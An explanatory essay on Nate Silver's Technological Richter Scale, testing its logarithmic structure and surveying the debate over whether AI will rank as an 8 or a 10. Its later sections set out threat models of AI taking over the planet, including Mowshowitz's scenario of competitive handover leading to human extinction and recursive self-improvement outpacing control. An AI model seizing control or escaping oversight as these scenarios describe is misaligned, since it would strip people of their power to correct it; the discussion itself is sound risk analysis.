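# Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale and where AI might rank on it

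## How the scale is defined and where it puts past inventions

The Technological Richter Scale (TRS) ranks technologies from 1 to 10 by how much they change the world. Nate Silver, the statistician and poker player who created the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, proposed it in *On the Edge: The Art of Risking Everything* (2024). The book is about people who take calculated risks for a living, including gamblers, venture capitalists and the builders of artificial intelligence (AI).

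The levels rate a technology's impact on society, not its capability. A brilliant prototype that never leaves the workshop is a 3, while the Post-it Note, a piece of paper with weak glue on the back, is a 6.

The table condenses Silver's definitions, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter largely about AI, also reports where Silver puts the microwave oven and the blockchain (the shared digital ledger behind cryptocurrencies).

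| Level | What it takes | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | Someone acts on the idea but never spreads it | A better way to brine a chicken, known to one family |
| 3 | The idea enters an official record | A patent or a prototype |
| 4 | Somebody pays for it | A product on sale, or a sale of the rights |
| 5 | Commercial success that matters within a category | Cool Ranch Doritos; the leading windshield wipers |
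| 6 | Disruption of one field and ripples beyond it; on the short list for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), microwave oven (6), VCR (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7), blockchain (in the 7s) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, disruptive throughout society | Electricity, cars, the internet |
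| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | A new epoch, for the planet as well as for humanity | Humans becoming the dominant species |

The only past event Silver places at level 10 is the rise of humans to dominance over the Earth, which is not really an invention. He ties it to the Holocene, the geological epoch covering roughly the past twelve thousand years. AI that took this position away from humans would also be a 10. The blog post *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, from Second Thoughts, interprets level 10 the same way and places agriculture, the Industrial Revolution and the atomic bomb below it.

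### What Silver borrows from earthquakes

Silver takes two features from the scale that the seismologist Charles Richter introduced in 1935. Silver's scale is logarithmic, so a 7 has ten times the impact of a 6 and a hundred times the impact of a 5. Inventions with more impact are also rarer, with 6s occurring about ten times as often as 7s.

Silver gives a slightly inaccurate description of Richter's scale, calling it a measure of energy and a magnitude 7 earthquake ten times more powerful than a magnitude 6. Richter based magnitude on the largest wave that an earthquake traced on a particular type of seismograph, corrected for distance, as the US Geological Survey (USGS) explains in *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*. Each whole step on his scale means ten times the wave amplitude and about 32 times the energy.

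This distinction rarely matters, since Silver can stipulate a factor of ten, but it does affect the totals when one adds events up. An earthquake one magnitude larger is about a tenth as common but releases about 32 times the energy, so earthquakes at each magnitude release about three times as much energy in total as those one magnitude below. On Silver's scale, an invention one level up is a tenth as common and has ten times the impact, so every level contributes the same total. A century of Post-it-grade inventions, at one a year, would therefore have the same total impact as electricity.

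That seems wrong because it takes the tenfold steps literally. If the Post-it note is a 6.0 and electricity is an 8.0, electricity has had a hundred times the impact of the Post-it note. Moving electricity up to 8.9 only raises the ratio to about 800. Both ratios seem far too low, whether impact is measured in money, hours saved or years of life. The steps near the top are probably much larger than tenfold, or else the numbers give only an order and a rough sense of distance.

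### How rare should an 8 be?

Earthquakes follow the rarity rule closely. *Earthquake Facts and Statistics*, an archived reference table, lists yearly averages of 1 earthquake of magnitude 8 or higher, 15 in the 7s, 134 in the 6s and 1,319 in the 5s. The counts keep rising about tenfold with each step down, reaching 1.3 million in the 2s, although the figures below magnitude 5 are estimates.

Silver's definitions imply roughly how often each level should occur, which allows a similar check on technology. A 6 competes for technology of the year, a 7 stands out in its decade, and an 8 is a candidate for technology of the century. If the pattern continues, a 9 should occur about once a millennium and a 10 about once every ten thousand years. Over the twelve thousand years Silver gives for the Holocene, that would mean about twelve 9s and one 10.

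This fits the top of the scale fairly well. Silver writes that the 9s can be counted "on one or two hands", and he names five. Fire should be left out of the count, because humans and their ancestors used it long before the Holocene. He lists a single 10.

The 8s fit a rate of one per century less well. Electric power, cars and the internet all reached the public within little more than a century. If 8s arrived at random and averaged one a century, only about 8 percent of centuries would have three or more. Three is also a low count, because Silver gives these only as examples. Mowshowitz thinks credit cards and mobile phones are both plausible 8s. Including them brings the count to five, and only about 0.4 percent of centuries would have five or more at the same average rate.

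Reading "a candidate for technology of the century" to allow several 8s per century makes the scale fit poorly at levels 9 and 10. Under the tenfold rule, three 8s a century imply three 9s a millennium. That would mean 36 level 9 technologies since the Holocene began, far more than two hands can count, and three or four 10s, where Silver has one.

The better explanation, I would guess most historians would say, is that inventions do not arrive at a steady rate.

 

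Observational Epidemiology (2018), a blog on statistics and technology, points to surges of innovation in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when electricity and internal combustion arrived together, and again during the Cold War. It also criticizes people for distorting the historical record to make progress look like a smooth acceleration. Second Thoughts, another blog, does see acceleration, at least in the economy, because the percentage growth rate has risen over the past two millennia. A reader replied there that on a logarithmic chart the growth looks more like a series of periods of steady growth, the latest running since 1950. The two blogs disagree about the shape of the curve, but neither account fits a constant rate of one 8 per century throughout history.

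The number of major earthquakes varies from year to year around a long-term average of 16, with 6 in 1989 and 23 in 2010, according to USGS's *Why are we having so many earthquakes?* Inventions depend on earlier ones in a way that earthquakes don't. The internet, for example, needed electricity first. A long-run average for 8s is therefore a poor guide to how many to expect this century.

The rarity rule fails completely at the bottom of the scale. One 6 a year implies only a thousand 3s, but patent offices receive millions of applications annually. It also implies only a hundred thousand 1s, or one half-formed thought a year for every eighty thousand people. The lower levels are meant to give the reader a feel for the steps, and Silver's use of the scale does not depend on them.

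### What a level measures

In *Innovations have huge impacts on humanity. But which ideas matter the most?*, the podcaster Sam Webster Harris notes that Silver's book gives about a page of instructions for the scale. This leaves much open to interpretation, but Silver was not trying to build a measuring instrument.

The scale's largest gap is that it has no unit of impact. Earthquake magnitude has no physical unit or meaningful zero either, but *Magnitude and Intensity*, from the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network (PNSN), describes how seismologists could do without them. They could pick a reference earthquake, call it magnitude 1, and give magnitude 2 to any earthquake that moves the ground ten times as much at the same distance. Somebody could try this with technology by fixing the Post-it note at 6.0, but Silver does not specify what quantity would have to be ten times larger for a 7.0.

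Silver's scale resembles the Modified Mercalli scale more closely than the Richter scale. The Modified Mercalli scale, which Harry Wood and Frank Neumann developed in 1931, grades an earthquake's effects at a given place, from imperceptible shaking through damaged chimneys to total destruction. USGS's *The Modified Mercalli Intensity Scale* describes it as "an arbitrary ranking based on observed effects", without a mathematical basis. Silver's levels are similarly based on observed effects, from influence beyond a single field to changes in everyday life to disruption throughout society.

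An earthquake has one magnitude but many intensities, because the shaking depends on distance and local ground conditions. USGS now gives less weight to some of the original criteria for the highest Mercalli levels because it found that they reflected weak ground more than strong shaking. A technology's effects similarly depend on the society that adopts it, which complicates giving it a single rating. Printers in China and Korea used movable type centuries before Gutenberg, with much less upheaval than followed in Europe, so the printing press's rating of 9 partly reflects European society.

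Silver also doesn't say when to measure an invention's impact. The printing press has had almost six centuries to have effects, and the internet a few decades. The VCR has almost disappeared, so its rating of 6.8 or 6.9 must describe either its peak effect or its total effect, and the two could differ greatly for a technology that lasts. Readers supply their own standards. The blog Bayesian Investor, in its 2024 review of *On the Edge*, describes an 8 as the most important invention since the internet. That test is easier than Silver's, because an invention could pass it and still matter much less than the internet.

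It is also unclear where one technology ends and another begins. Social media is a high 7 and runs on the internet, an 8, which runs on electricity, another 8, so the impact of social media could be counted once or three times. Mowshowitz wants a higher rating for credit cards, "at least if you include debit cards", which shows how much a ranking can depend on what a label covers. The problem is worst at the top of the scale, where agriculture is a 9 and human dominance of the planet is a 10, even though humans came to dominate largely through their technologies and agriculture was surely among the most important of them.

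### Why nuclear weapons are a 9

Silver ranks nuclear weapons at 9, though he calls them "something of an odd case". He concedes that their effect on daily life is not obvious to people living under a superpower's nuclear umbrella, but adds that someone in Ukraine might feel differently. He bases the ranking on expected value (the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability), because nuclear weapons were the first invention with the potential to destroy humanity.

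This kind of reasoning has large effects on a logarithmic scale. If, for illustration, the destruction of humanity counted as a 10, a one-in-ten chance of it would have the same expected impact as a certain 9, and a one-in-a-hundred chance the same as a certain 8. Silver's rating of nuclear weapons therefore depends on a probability, which he does not state when he gives the rating. His 9 for the printing press, by contrast, is based on effects that have already occurred.

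The scale counts both good and bad impact, so the printing press and the hydrogen bomb share a level. Some older schemes for classifying innovations separated different kinds of effect. The management scholars William Abernathy and Kim Clark, for example, drew a "transilience map" with one axis for an innovation's effect on an organisation's existing knowledge and resources, and another for its effect on the competitive marketplace. Silver's scale uses a single number for all of society, so a high rating doesn't indicate who gains or loses.

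### Disputed rankings

Mowshowitz finds the scale useful but disagrees with several placements. He thinks Silver underrates credit cards, since smooth payments matter a lot, and he suggests compressing the lower levels to make room at the top. His main complaint is that Silver puts the blockchain in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6, which implies that the blockchain has had several times the impact of the microwave, and perhaps more than ten times. Mowshowitz would give the blockchain a low 6 at best.

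He supports this with a rough calculation. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, estimated that the microwave has saved people time worth $4.5 trillion, while all cryptocurrency together had a market value of about $2 trillion. On a logarithmic scale, that difference is only about a third of a level. Mowshowitz argues that the true gap is much wider, because the microwave has other benefits and the market value of cryptocurrency is inflated. He is probably right that the microwave ranks higher, but he is comparing the total value of time saved over the years with a market price at a single moment. Such mismatches are common when people compare impacts without an agreed unit.

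Mowshowitz also ran polls that set inventions against each other. The blockchain lost heavily to various 6s and the microwave to established 7s, while electricity beat the internet, cars and air conditioning. Polls like these are a reasonable check on the order of the rankings. If respondents consistently prefer supposed 6s to a supposed 7, at least one of those inventions is ranked wrongly. The blockchain result is fairly strong evidence against its ranking, even though the voters were followers of one writer.

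Votes between pairs of inventions cannot test the scale's tenfold steps, because the margin shows how many people agree that one invention mattered more, not how much more it mattered. If everyone thinks one invention mattered slightly more than another, it wins unanimously. Electricity's victory over the internet could mean that electricity belongs among the 9s, or that it is an 8.6 and the internet an 8.2. To distinguish these cases, a pollster would have to ask how many times greater electricity's impact has been, and respondents would first have to agree on what to count as impact.

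## Where Silver places AI

Silver gives each past invention a level on the TRS, but most of AI's effects still lay in the future in 2024, so *On the Edge* charts its possible outcomes instead. One axis is the level AI eventually reaches, and the other is how good or bad the result is. The chart needs both axes because a TRS level doesn't distinguish good impact from bad.

### The chart of outcomes

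Silver drew a line across the chart to mark the threshold that AI had already passed. Mowshowitz, who goes through the chart level by level, would move the line up. He concedes that AI in 2024 had not yet had as much impact as the inventions at level 7, but thinks it inevitably will if civilisation carries on more or less normally. The line would sit fairly low if one counts only the effects AI had already had by 2024, and higher if one includes those that were bound to follow as people found uses for existing models.

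At levels 7, 8 and 9, Silver spreads the outcomes between good and bad. Mowshowitz doesn't give Silver's exact shares, but he finds the chart too pessimistic at level 8. He would put at least 70 percent on the most positive outcomes there, so Silver presumably put less. Mowshowitz considers the spread at level 9 reasonable.

At level 10, Silver gives even odds to a very good result and a very bad one, with nothing in between. This makes sense because a 10 means that something other than humanity runs the planet. How people fare would then depend on what it does with that power, and it is hard to picture a result that leaves their lives roughly as they were.

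The even odds apply only if AI reaches 10. The estimates Silver has endorsed for the overall chance of an AI catastrophe are much lower than 50 percent, but he regards a 10 as a terrible gamble. In an interview recorded in September 2024 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, Silver doubted that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, would accept 50/50 odds in exchange for AI's benefits. One source had told him that Altman might accept 90/10.

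This wide spread of outcomes fits the rest of the book. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post with the same text as the Bayesian Investor review, Silver listened carefully to Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic writers on AI, but decided Yudkowsky was too much of a "hedgehog", a thinker who relies on one big idea. Silver prefers a range of less certain models, such as those of the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra.

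### What would make AI a 10

Silver writes that AI could reach level 10 by taking the dominant position on Earth from humans or by bringing about some other form of "technological singularity". The computer scientist Ray Kurzweil popularised this term for a hypothesised, extremely rapid takeoff in technological progress.

Both tests measure impact, so a superintelligence that never left the laboratory would not be a 10. The first test does not strictly require superintelligence, because humans could gradually hand over control to systems that were merely cheaper and faster than people, and end up no longer in charge.

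It is less clear how much control humans would have to lose for AI to rank as a 10. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Silver described a future in which AIs and a few chief executives hold 90 percent of the world's decision-making capacity, while everybody else gets good video games and some nominal agency. He said that some people include such outcomes in their p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI destroys civilisation or leaves it in a dystopia. Silver's definition doesn't settle whether this future would be a 10, because AI would have taken over much of humanity's position but some humans would still share it.

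The singularity test has a similar problem, because Silver doesn't say how fast progress would have to be to count as a singularity. If AI did fifty years of medical research in a decade, that would be astonishing, but whether it opened a new epoch for the planet would depend on what else changed.

Silver assigns half of his probability at level 10 to very good outcomes. In the singularity route, humans could stay in charge and become vastly better off. Even the takeover route doesn't necessarily mean extinction, though people would depend on the goodwill of whatever took over.

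### From a "base case" to a matrix

Silver was fairly cautious about AI in the autumn of 2024. He told 80,000 Hours that there was "a pretty strong base case" for AI as a very important technology, then described how rarely 7s, 8s and 9s should occur without saying which of them AI would be. He thought a fast takeoff had become quite a bit less likely. He expected plateaus because developers had to keep adding computing power and had already used much of the text on the internet. He also thought the step from near-human to superhuman capability might take a lot longer than a simple extrapolation suggested.

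Silver still expected a large impact. He had just taken his first ride in a Waymo, a driverless taxi, and said he would be shocked if driverless cars didn't make a huge difference to society. So he could expect capabilities to level off for a while and still think the existing ones would have much more impact.

Silver also considered outcomes in the middle of the good-to-bad axis. He called one of them "hyper-commodified casino capitalism", in which companies use AI to work out the most that each customer will pay for a flight and charge exactly that. People with good intuitions about what the algorithms were doing could profit, and others would be tricked. He called this dystopia catastrophic, though not existential.

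Despite these worries, Silver argued that it would be selfish for people in rich countries to stop AI for decades. Most of the world is far poorer than Norway, and by his account global economic growth peaked in roughly the 1970s. He also argued that somebody who declined to press a button that ended AI development for good could reconsider in ten years, though he admitted that this was easier to say at a time when language models seemed to be improving more slowly. He was more open to short pauses. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, put Silver's p(doom) at 2 to 20 percent, and Silver did not object.

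Four months later, Silver placed AI on the scale in *It's time to come to grips with AI*, a January 2025 post in his newsletter Silver Bulletin. He wrote that even the bearish case was "a high 7 or low 8". Bearish here means sceptical about AI's importance, not worried about its danger. The book puts social media at a high 7 and the internet at 8, so in Silver's view even a disappointing AI would rank near those two.

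Silver thought a middle outcome might be the default, and his best analogy for it was the Industrial Revolution. The Industrial Revolution is hard to place on the TRS because it was a cluster of inventions spread over many decades, and the scale rates technologies one at a time. The book's definitions don't list it at any level. It works better as an analogy, since industrialisation changed how most people lived and worked, left humans in charge, and made their descendants much richer after a good deal of misery and unrest.

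The post also contained a two-by-two matrix, with AI's importance on one axis and its goodness on the other. It simplifies the book's chart by reducing the levels to more or less important and the range of results to good or bad. The matrix shows how people can share a verdict on AI for incompatible reasons. Someone who thinks that chatbots are overhyped and fill the internet with rubbish would rate AI as unimportant and bad, while someone who fears extinction would rate it as important and bad.

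Simplifying the chart to four boxes, though, leaves out how the odds of a good result depend on the level and that the mild results disappear at 10. It also leaves out the difference between a technology comparable to the internet and one that begins a new geological epoch.

Silver also wrote in January that his p(doom) was in line with the expert consensus, which he put at 5 to 10 percent. Combined with the chart, this gives a rough idea of how likely he thought a 10 was. If doom is the same as a very bad 10, and half of all 10s are very bad, his estimate implies a 10 to 20 percent chance of reaching level 10. Any chance of doom at lower levels would reduce that figure. The calculation mixes a chart from 2024 with an estimate from 2025, so it is only a consistency check, but it does show that Silver could take a 10 seriously without expecting one.

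### Slower than expected, then "way too fast"

In July 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Silver to revisit his predictions in *Nate Silver on Life’s Mixed Strategies* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). Silver said that AI progress was at about the 40th percentile of what he had expected a year earlier, slightly slower than his median forecast. He was also less convinced that an intelligence explosion was coming, though he added that he had probably never been convinced.

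Most of the conversation was about capability. Silver stood by his earlier forecast that AI would need at least 10 to 15 years to match human superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. Cowen expected one to two years. AI had just performed at gold-medal level at the Math Olympiad, but Silver distinguished static problems from situations where the inputs keep changing. Language models were then very bad at poker, for example, where players have to adapt to each other within seconds. Cowen replied that superforecasters mostly have good methods and discipline rather than genius.

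Silver also warned against assuming that an AI that can do desk jobs would also be superintelligent or able to do physical work. Automating desk jobs could have an enormous impact without meeting either test for a 10 on the TRS. Silver was describing the models of mid-2025, before GPT-5 was released, and neither the 40th percentile nor the superforecaster date translates into a TRS level.

He came closer to a full forecast that September, in ChinaTalk's *Nate Silver on AI, Politics, and Power*. He gave a 25 percent chance that AI "blows our socks off" on a relatively short timeline and another 25 percent that it does so over one to three decades. He gave the remaining 50 percent to AI being a more important technology than the internet or the automobile, but not fundamentally reshaping human dynamics across a broad range of fields.

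Cars and the internet are two of the book's standard examples of an 8, but Silver didn't convert these odds into TRS levels, and doing so is difficult. If every sock-blowing outcome were a 10, with even odds of being very bad, the chance of a very bad result would be 25 percent, far above the 5 to 10 percent he had endorsed in January. Perhaps his phrase covers many outcomes short of a 10, or perhaps his odds had changed. His split leaves no probability for AI turning out less important than the internet. It also includes dates, which matter a lot to anyone making plans and which a TRS level leaves out.

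Silver told ChinaTalk that politics and international relations were among the fields more resistant to AI solutions. He doubted that AI would become super-persuasive, because voters who receive the same clever fundraising email fifty times learn to ignore it. But in a newsletter post early in 2026, he predicted that AI would have large political effects and rejected the idea of a "gentle singularity." The phrase comes from a 2025 essay in which Altman argued that the transition would feel manageable to people living through it. Silver's two positions are compatible, because AI could be poor at running a country and still upend its politics by threatening the jobs or status of millions of voters.

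The politics came up again in *Why does everyone hate data centers?*, a conversation with the reporter Jasmine Sun, who had just returned from the Midwest. Silver wrote in the introduction about how out of touch Silicon Valley had become with the concerns of the rest of the country.

By late 2026 his tone was much harsher. On 24 November Silver (2026) posted a Substack note quoting that day's newsletter, *AI is moving way too fast*. He called the situation "increasingly unhinged" and said it seemed "insane" that OpenAI, Anthropic and other labs were racing toward recursive superintelligence, meaning AI that improves itself, without a confident plan to control it or align it with broader human interests.

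This is very different from Silver's position in the autumn of 2024, when slow progress made it easier for him to argue against stopping. But it is a judgement about the labs' conduct and does not require him to think a 10 is likely. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance can consistently call the race insane. Silver's last published TRS figure for AI appears to be the "high 7 or low 8" of January 2025, which was only his floor.

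## The dispute over whether AI stops at 8 or goes to 10

Silver's chart shows AI's possible impact as anywhere from 7 to 10. People disagree most about the top of that range, where AI could be as important as electricity or start a new epoch.

### The case for 8

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that AI is a tool that people can keep under control and whose effects will arrive over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor count even transformative technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They don't use Silver's scale, but he rates both of those technologies as 8s, which suggests that their view would put AI at about 8.

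They argue that several steps separate a better model from a changed society. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals learn to use the products, and organisations and laws eventually adapt. Each step can only happen so fast, and a better model does little to speed up the later ones. In a World Bank presentation, Narayanan gave the example of factory electrification. Owners at first replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The big gains came decades later, after they had rebuilt their factories around small motors on individual machines.

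*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a September 2025 follow-up, gives more recent examples. Air traffic controllers still rely on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite its obvious drawbacks. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1 percent of its users used them on any given day. AI also tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints still slow the rest.

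This view is compatible with very fast progress in the laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that people should not adopt their view because of a disappointing GPT-5, or abandon it because of a breakthrough the next day. They expect the limits outside the laboratory to hold even if AI starts to improve its own design, though they concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong in that case.

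The match with level 8 is loose, because Narayanan and Kapoor describe a median outcome for the foreseeable future and say they don't know what comes after it. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions their view even of the foreseeable future. It cites an interview in which Narayanan described chief executives handing most of their big decisions to AI, and argues that such systems would have to think much as humans do. A world run that way sounds like a bigger change than the internet, and could easily be a 9.

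### Naam on self-improvement

Slow adoption might not matter if AI began to improve itself at a runaway pace. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) argues that this is not imminent. He accepts that AI already helps build its successors, but estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a gain in capability speeds up research enough to produce a second gain a fifth as large, which produces a third a fifth as large again. The total, 1 + 1/5 + 1/25 and so on, is only 1.25 times the original gain. The process runs away only if each gain leads to another at least as large. Naam's own model is more elaborate, but this is how AI can speed up AI research without causing an explosion.

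The economics writer Noah Smith (2026) summarises Naam's reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* AI can automate only short stretches of the research process, and each improvement in AI produces a smaller speed-up than the last. Faster progress therefore requires exponentially more computing power and money. Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

All of this concerns how fast AI will advance, so it supports an 8 only indirectly, because AI that advanced gradually could still reach a 10. Naam expects AI to advance incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology. Smith, who published Naam's post on his blog, wrote in the introduction that the AI of 2040 would "look godlike" with or without an explosion.

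### Mowshowitz's steps from 8 to 10

Mowshowitz made the opposite case in 2024, when GPT-4 was still the usual standard of comparison. He began with the sceptics' scenario, which he calls "only internet big". In it, models stop improving at about the level of GPT-5, then unreleased. He thought an 8.0 was "already baked in" even without major improvements, because people had barely begun to use existing AI.

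He then added the improvements he was very confident about. Costs would fall at least tenfold, developers would build better software around the models, and people would work them into their lives. That took him to about 8.5, or roughly three times the impact of the internet if each point on the scale is taken literally as a tenfold increase. Many of his readers were less sure, and when he asked on Twitter how advanced models would have to be to reach a solid 8, only 45 percent agreed that the GPT-5 level would be enough.

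He argued that substantial advances beyond that level would take AI at least into the 9s. AI that good would probably be a superintelligence, far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, or could help people build one. Creating something smarter than humans would change the world far more than agriculture or fire, which are both 9s, so AI would reach 10. Mowshowitz finds it hard even to imagine AI stopping at 9, which he supposes would take "some miracle of physics".

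The weakest step in Mowshowitz's argument is from "GPT-5-level" AI to a 9 on the scale. "GPT-5-level" describes a capability and 9 describes an impact, but he treats the impact as a near-certain result of the capability. To people who doubt that something much smarter than humans would have much effect, he replies that their arguments often imply that humans could not have had much effect either. That reply works less well against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect large effects but dispute how quickly they will arrive and whether people will lose control.

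### Newman's slower route

Steve Newman, who writes Second Thoughts, describes a more gradual path to level 10. His "Richter 10.0 AI" depends on three technologies. The first is AI that can do almost anything people can, at least as fast and as well, including work that takes judgement and taste. The second is robots that can do the same for physical work, and the third is advances in materials and manufacturing that widen the range of things people can build. Newman sees a strong case for all this within 50 years, and possibly much sooner, but thinks predictions of massive change in the next few years are unrealistic.

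His threshold is adaptability. When past inventions eliminated jobs, people moved to work that machines couldn't do. If AI can learn the new work faster than people can retrain, they will have no other work to move to. One reader objected that AI doesn't improve this way, because users can rarely teach a model a task it fails at and have to wait for a better model. The reader's father got gibberish when he tried to transcribe handwritten documents with GPT-4o, but the later Gemini 3 did it well enough to be useful.

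Newman agrees that regulation and politics will slow AI down, but only "for a while". To show how AI might get around them, he imagines ten thousand robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055, where they need no building permits and take nobody's job. Their numbers double every year for a decade and every six months after that, reaching ten trillion by 2075. The scenario is far-fetched, and it assumes that robots can reproduce an entire industrial base, including chips. But it does counter Narayanan and Kapoor's point that adoption is slow when a technology has to pass through existing organisations, because a sufficiently independent AI could build new ones.

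Newman's forecast also conflicts less with theirs than it seems from the numbers 8 and 10. The TRS sets no time limit on a technology's impact, so AI could behave like a normal technology for thirty years and still end up as a 10. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) takes a similar view of AI sceptics in general. He broadly shares their doubts, but thinks their best arguments dispute only the speed and scale of the change, not its direction.

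### Are the optimists predicting an 8?

Mowshowitz thinks Silver's even odds of a good result at level 10 are too hopeful. In his baseline scenario, people create things smarter than themselves, which soon control the future, and few if any humans survive for long. This does not require malicious AI, because companies and countries that hand decisions to AI will outcompete those that don't, which pressures everyone to hand over more. Even after learning how to make AI do what its users want, humanity would have to agree on some way to restrain this competition. He still sees a chance of survival, but a large part of it is the chance that he is badly wrong about something.

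One reader of the post replied that neither outcome is a strong default. If everyone has capable AI that does what they want, governments and companies could use its almost unlimited cheap intellectual labour to manage the competition. Another reader suggested that AIs might care about people slightly even if their designers mostly failed to give them human values. Keeping existing humans comfortable would take a tiny fraction of such AIs' resources. The first reply is a good reason to doubt that competition alone leads almost inevitably to disaster, though neither reply shows that the odds are even.

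Mowshowitz also claims that most sensible arguments for AI turning out fine are really arguments that it won't reach 10. He wants people to say first what level they expect, for instance that they expect an 8 but would be very worried about a 9 or above.

Narayanan and Kapoor fit his description fairly well. They think controlling AI doesn't look particularly hard, but they start from the premise that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. Someone could consistently share their optimism about an 8 and Mowshowitz's fears about a 10.

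The claim does not describe other optimists well. Newman quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, calling AI more profound than electricity or fire, and fire is a 9 on the scale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks most people underestimate both how radical the benefits could be and how bad the risks could be. Mowshowitz himself lists thirteen kinds of argument that a level 10 AI would turn out fine, though he thinks little of most of them.

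A reader also pointed to serious thinkers, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who gave a good long-term outcome a decent probability. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that by November 2026 Christiano was warning that AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and calling for a pause. These positions are compatible, since a good 10 might be achievable only with more time to prepare. Mowshowitz's advice to state the level first is therefore better than his generalisation about optimists. Stating the level would quickly separate people who expect a manageable 8 from those who hope for a wonderful 10.

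### Does capability keep rising?

In 2024 Mowshowitz took seriously the sceptical argument that AI might be near the top of an S-curve, where progress flattens because developers run short of data and techniques. He expected to learn a lot from the first GPT-5-level models.

Developers have since gone well past that level. Dan Williams cites measurements by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. METR tracks the length of the longest software tasks that models can complete half the time, and since 2024 that length has doubled every three or four months, which is at least eightfold growth a year.

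In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians verified it the next day (Kai Williams, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, 2026). Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected a proof in about 2035 (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's warning that the same methods should work on anything people can definitely test, including attempts to make AI better at making AI.

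The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) relies on the same idea in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* when he predicts superintelligence by 2030. He argues that researchers can measure progress in AI directly, for example by how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so AI could become excellent at AI research while it is still bad at most jobs. It could then use that skill to fix its other weaknesses. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, which carry a million-dollar reward each, but can't be his video editor. Cindy Wu replied that finding measures worth optimising is most of the work.

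METR has also looked for the feedback loop itself. In a November 2026 report, it estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. It guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Eryk Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR considered most useful. Still, the finding counts against Naam's September statement that progress wasn't accelerating.

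Faster progress doesn't show that the loop can sustain itself, because a loop that fades out can also speed progress up temporarily. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whose work Smith summarises, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress requires more resources than the last.

The next two years should provide evidence on this dispute. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless there is a deliberate slowdown. If AI takes over most AI research and progress barely speeds up, Naam will look right. If progress keeps accelerating without a matching rise in spending and computing power, that would be strong evidence against him.

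### Does capability turn into impact?

The Riemann proof is very strong evidence of what AI can do, but almost no evidence of its impact. Mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis and proved many results that assumed it, so the proof changes few people's daily lives. AI's level on the scale depends on what else people do with systems that can find such proofs.

The same generation of models does less well on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of her employer, the research group Epoch AI. No model met Epoch's standard for its staff on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. The models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

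Hong's test also measures capability, but on work that is much harder to grade than a proof. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks favour tasks with easily checked answers, which helps scores run ahead of economic effects. The best models in their October report averaged 65 percent. If the two rounds are comparable, the top score rose by 17 points in under a month, so this gap between mathematics and office work may not last long.

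Data on AI use comes closer to measuring its impact. In his 2025 World Bank presentation, Narayanan cited a figure of 40 percent of US adults using generative AI, but noted that this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points.

Such small effects fit the normal-technology view, but the figures predate the models Hong tested. Hours of use also measure impact imperfectly, because an hour with a much better model can be worth far more.

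Software development is a better test of the normal-technology view, because AI is good at it and companies adopted it quickly. In a later Substack note, Narayanan writes that AI now produces nearly all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster, and the benefit to users remains unclear. He predicts that even fully automating the tasks in most office jobs wouldn't cause a sudden jump, because people would still do the work between tasks, which is hard to specify.

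So events have confirmed only half of Mowshowitz's 2024 argument. Models advanced substantially beyond GPT-5, but AI's impact so far is nowhere near ten times that of the internet, as a 9 would require. He can fairly reply that a level describes a technology's eventual impact, but a claim about eventual impact with no date is very hard to refute. If much better models than GPT-6 spent a decade in general use and companies still depended on human decisions, his inference from capability to level 9 would look mistaken.

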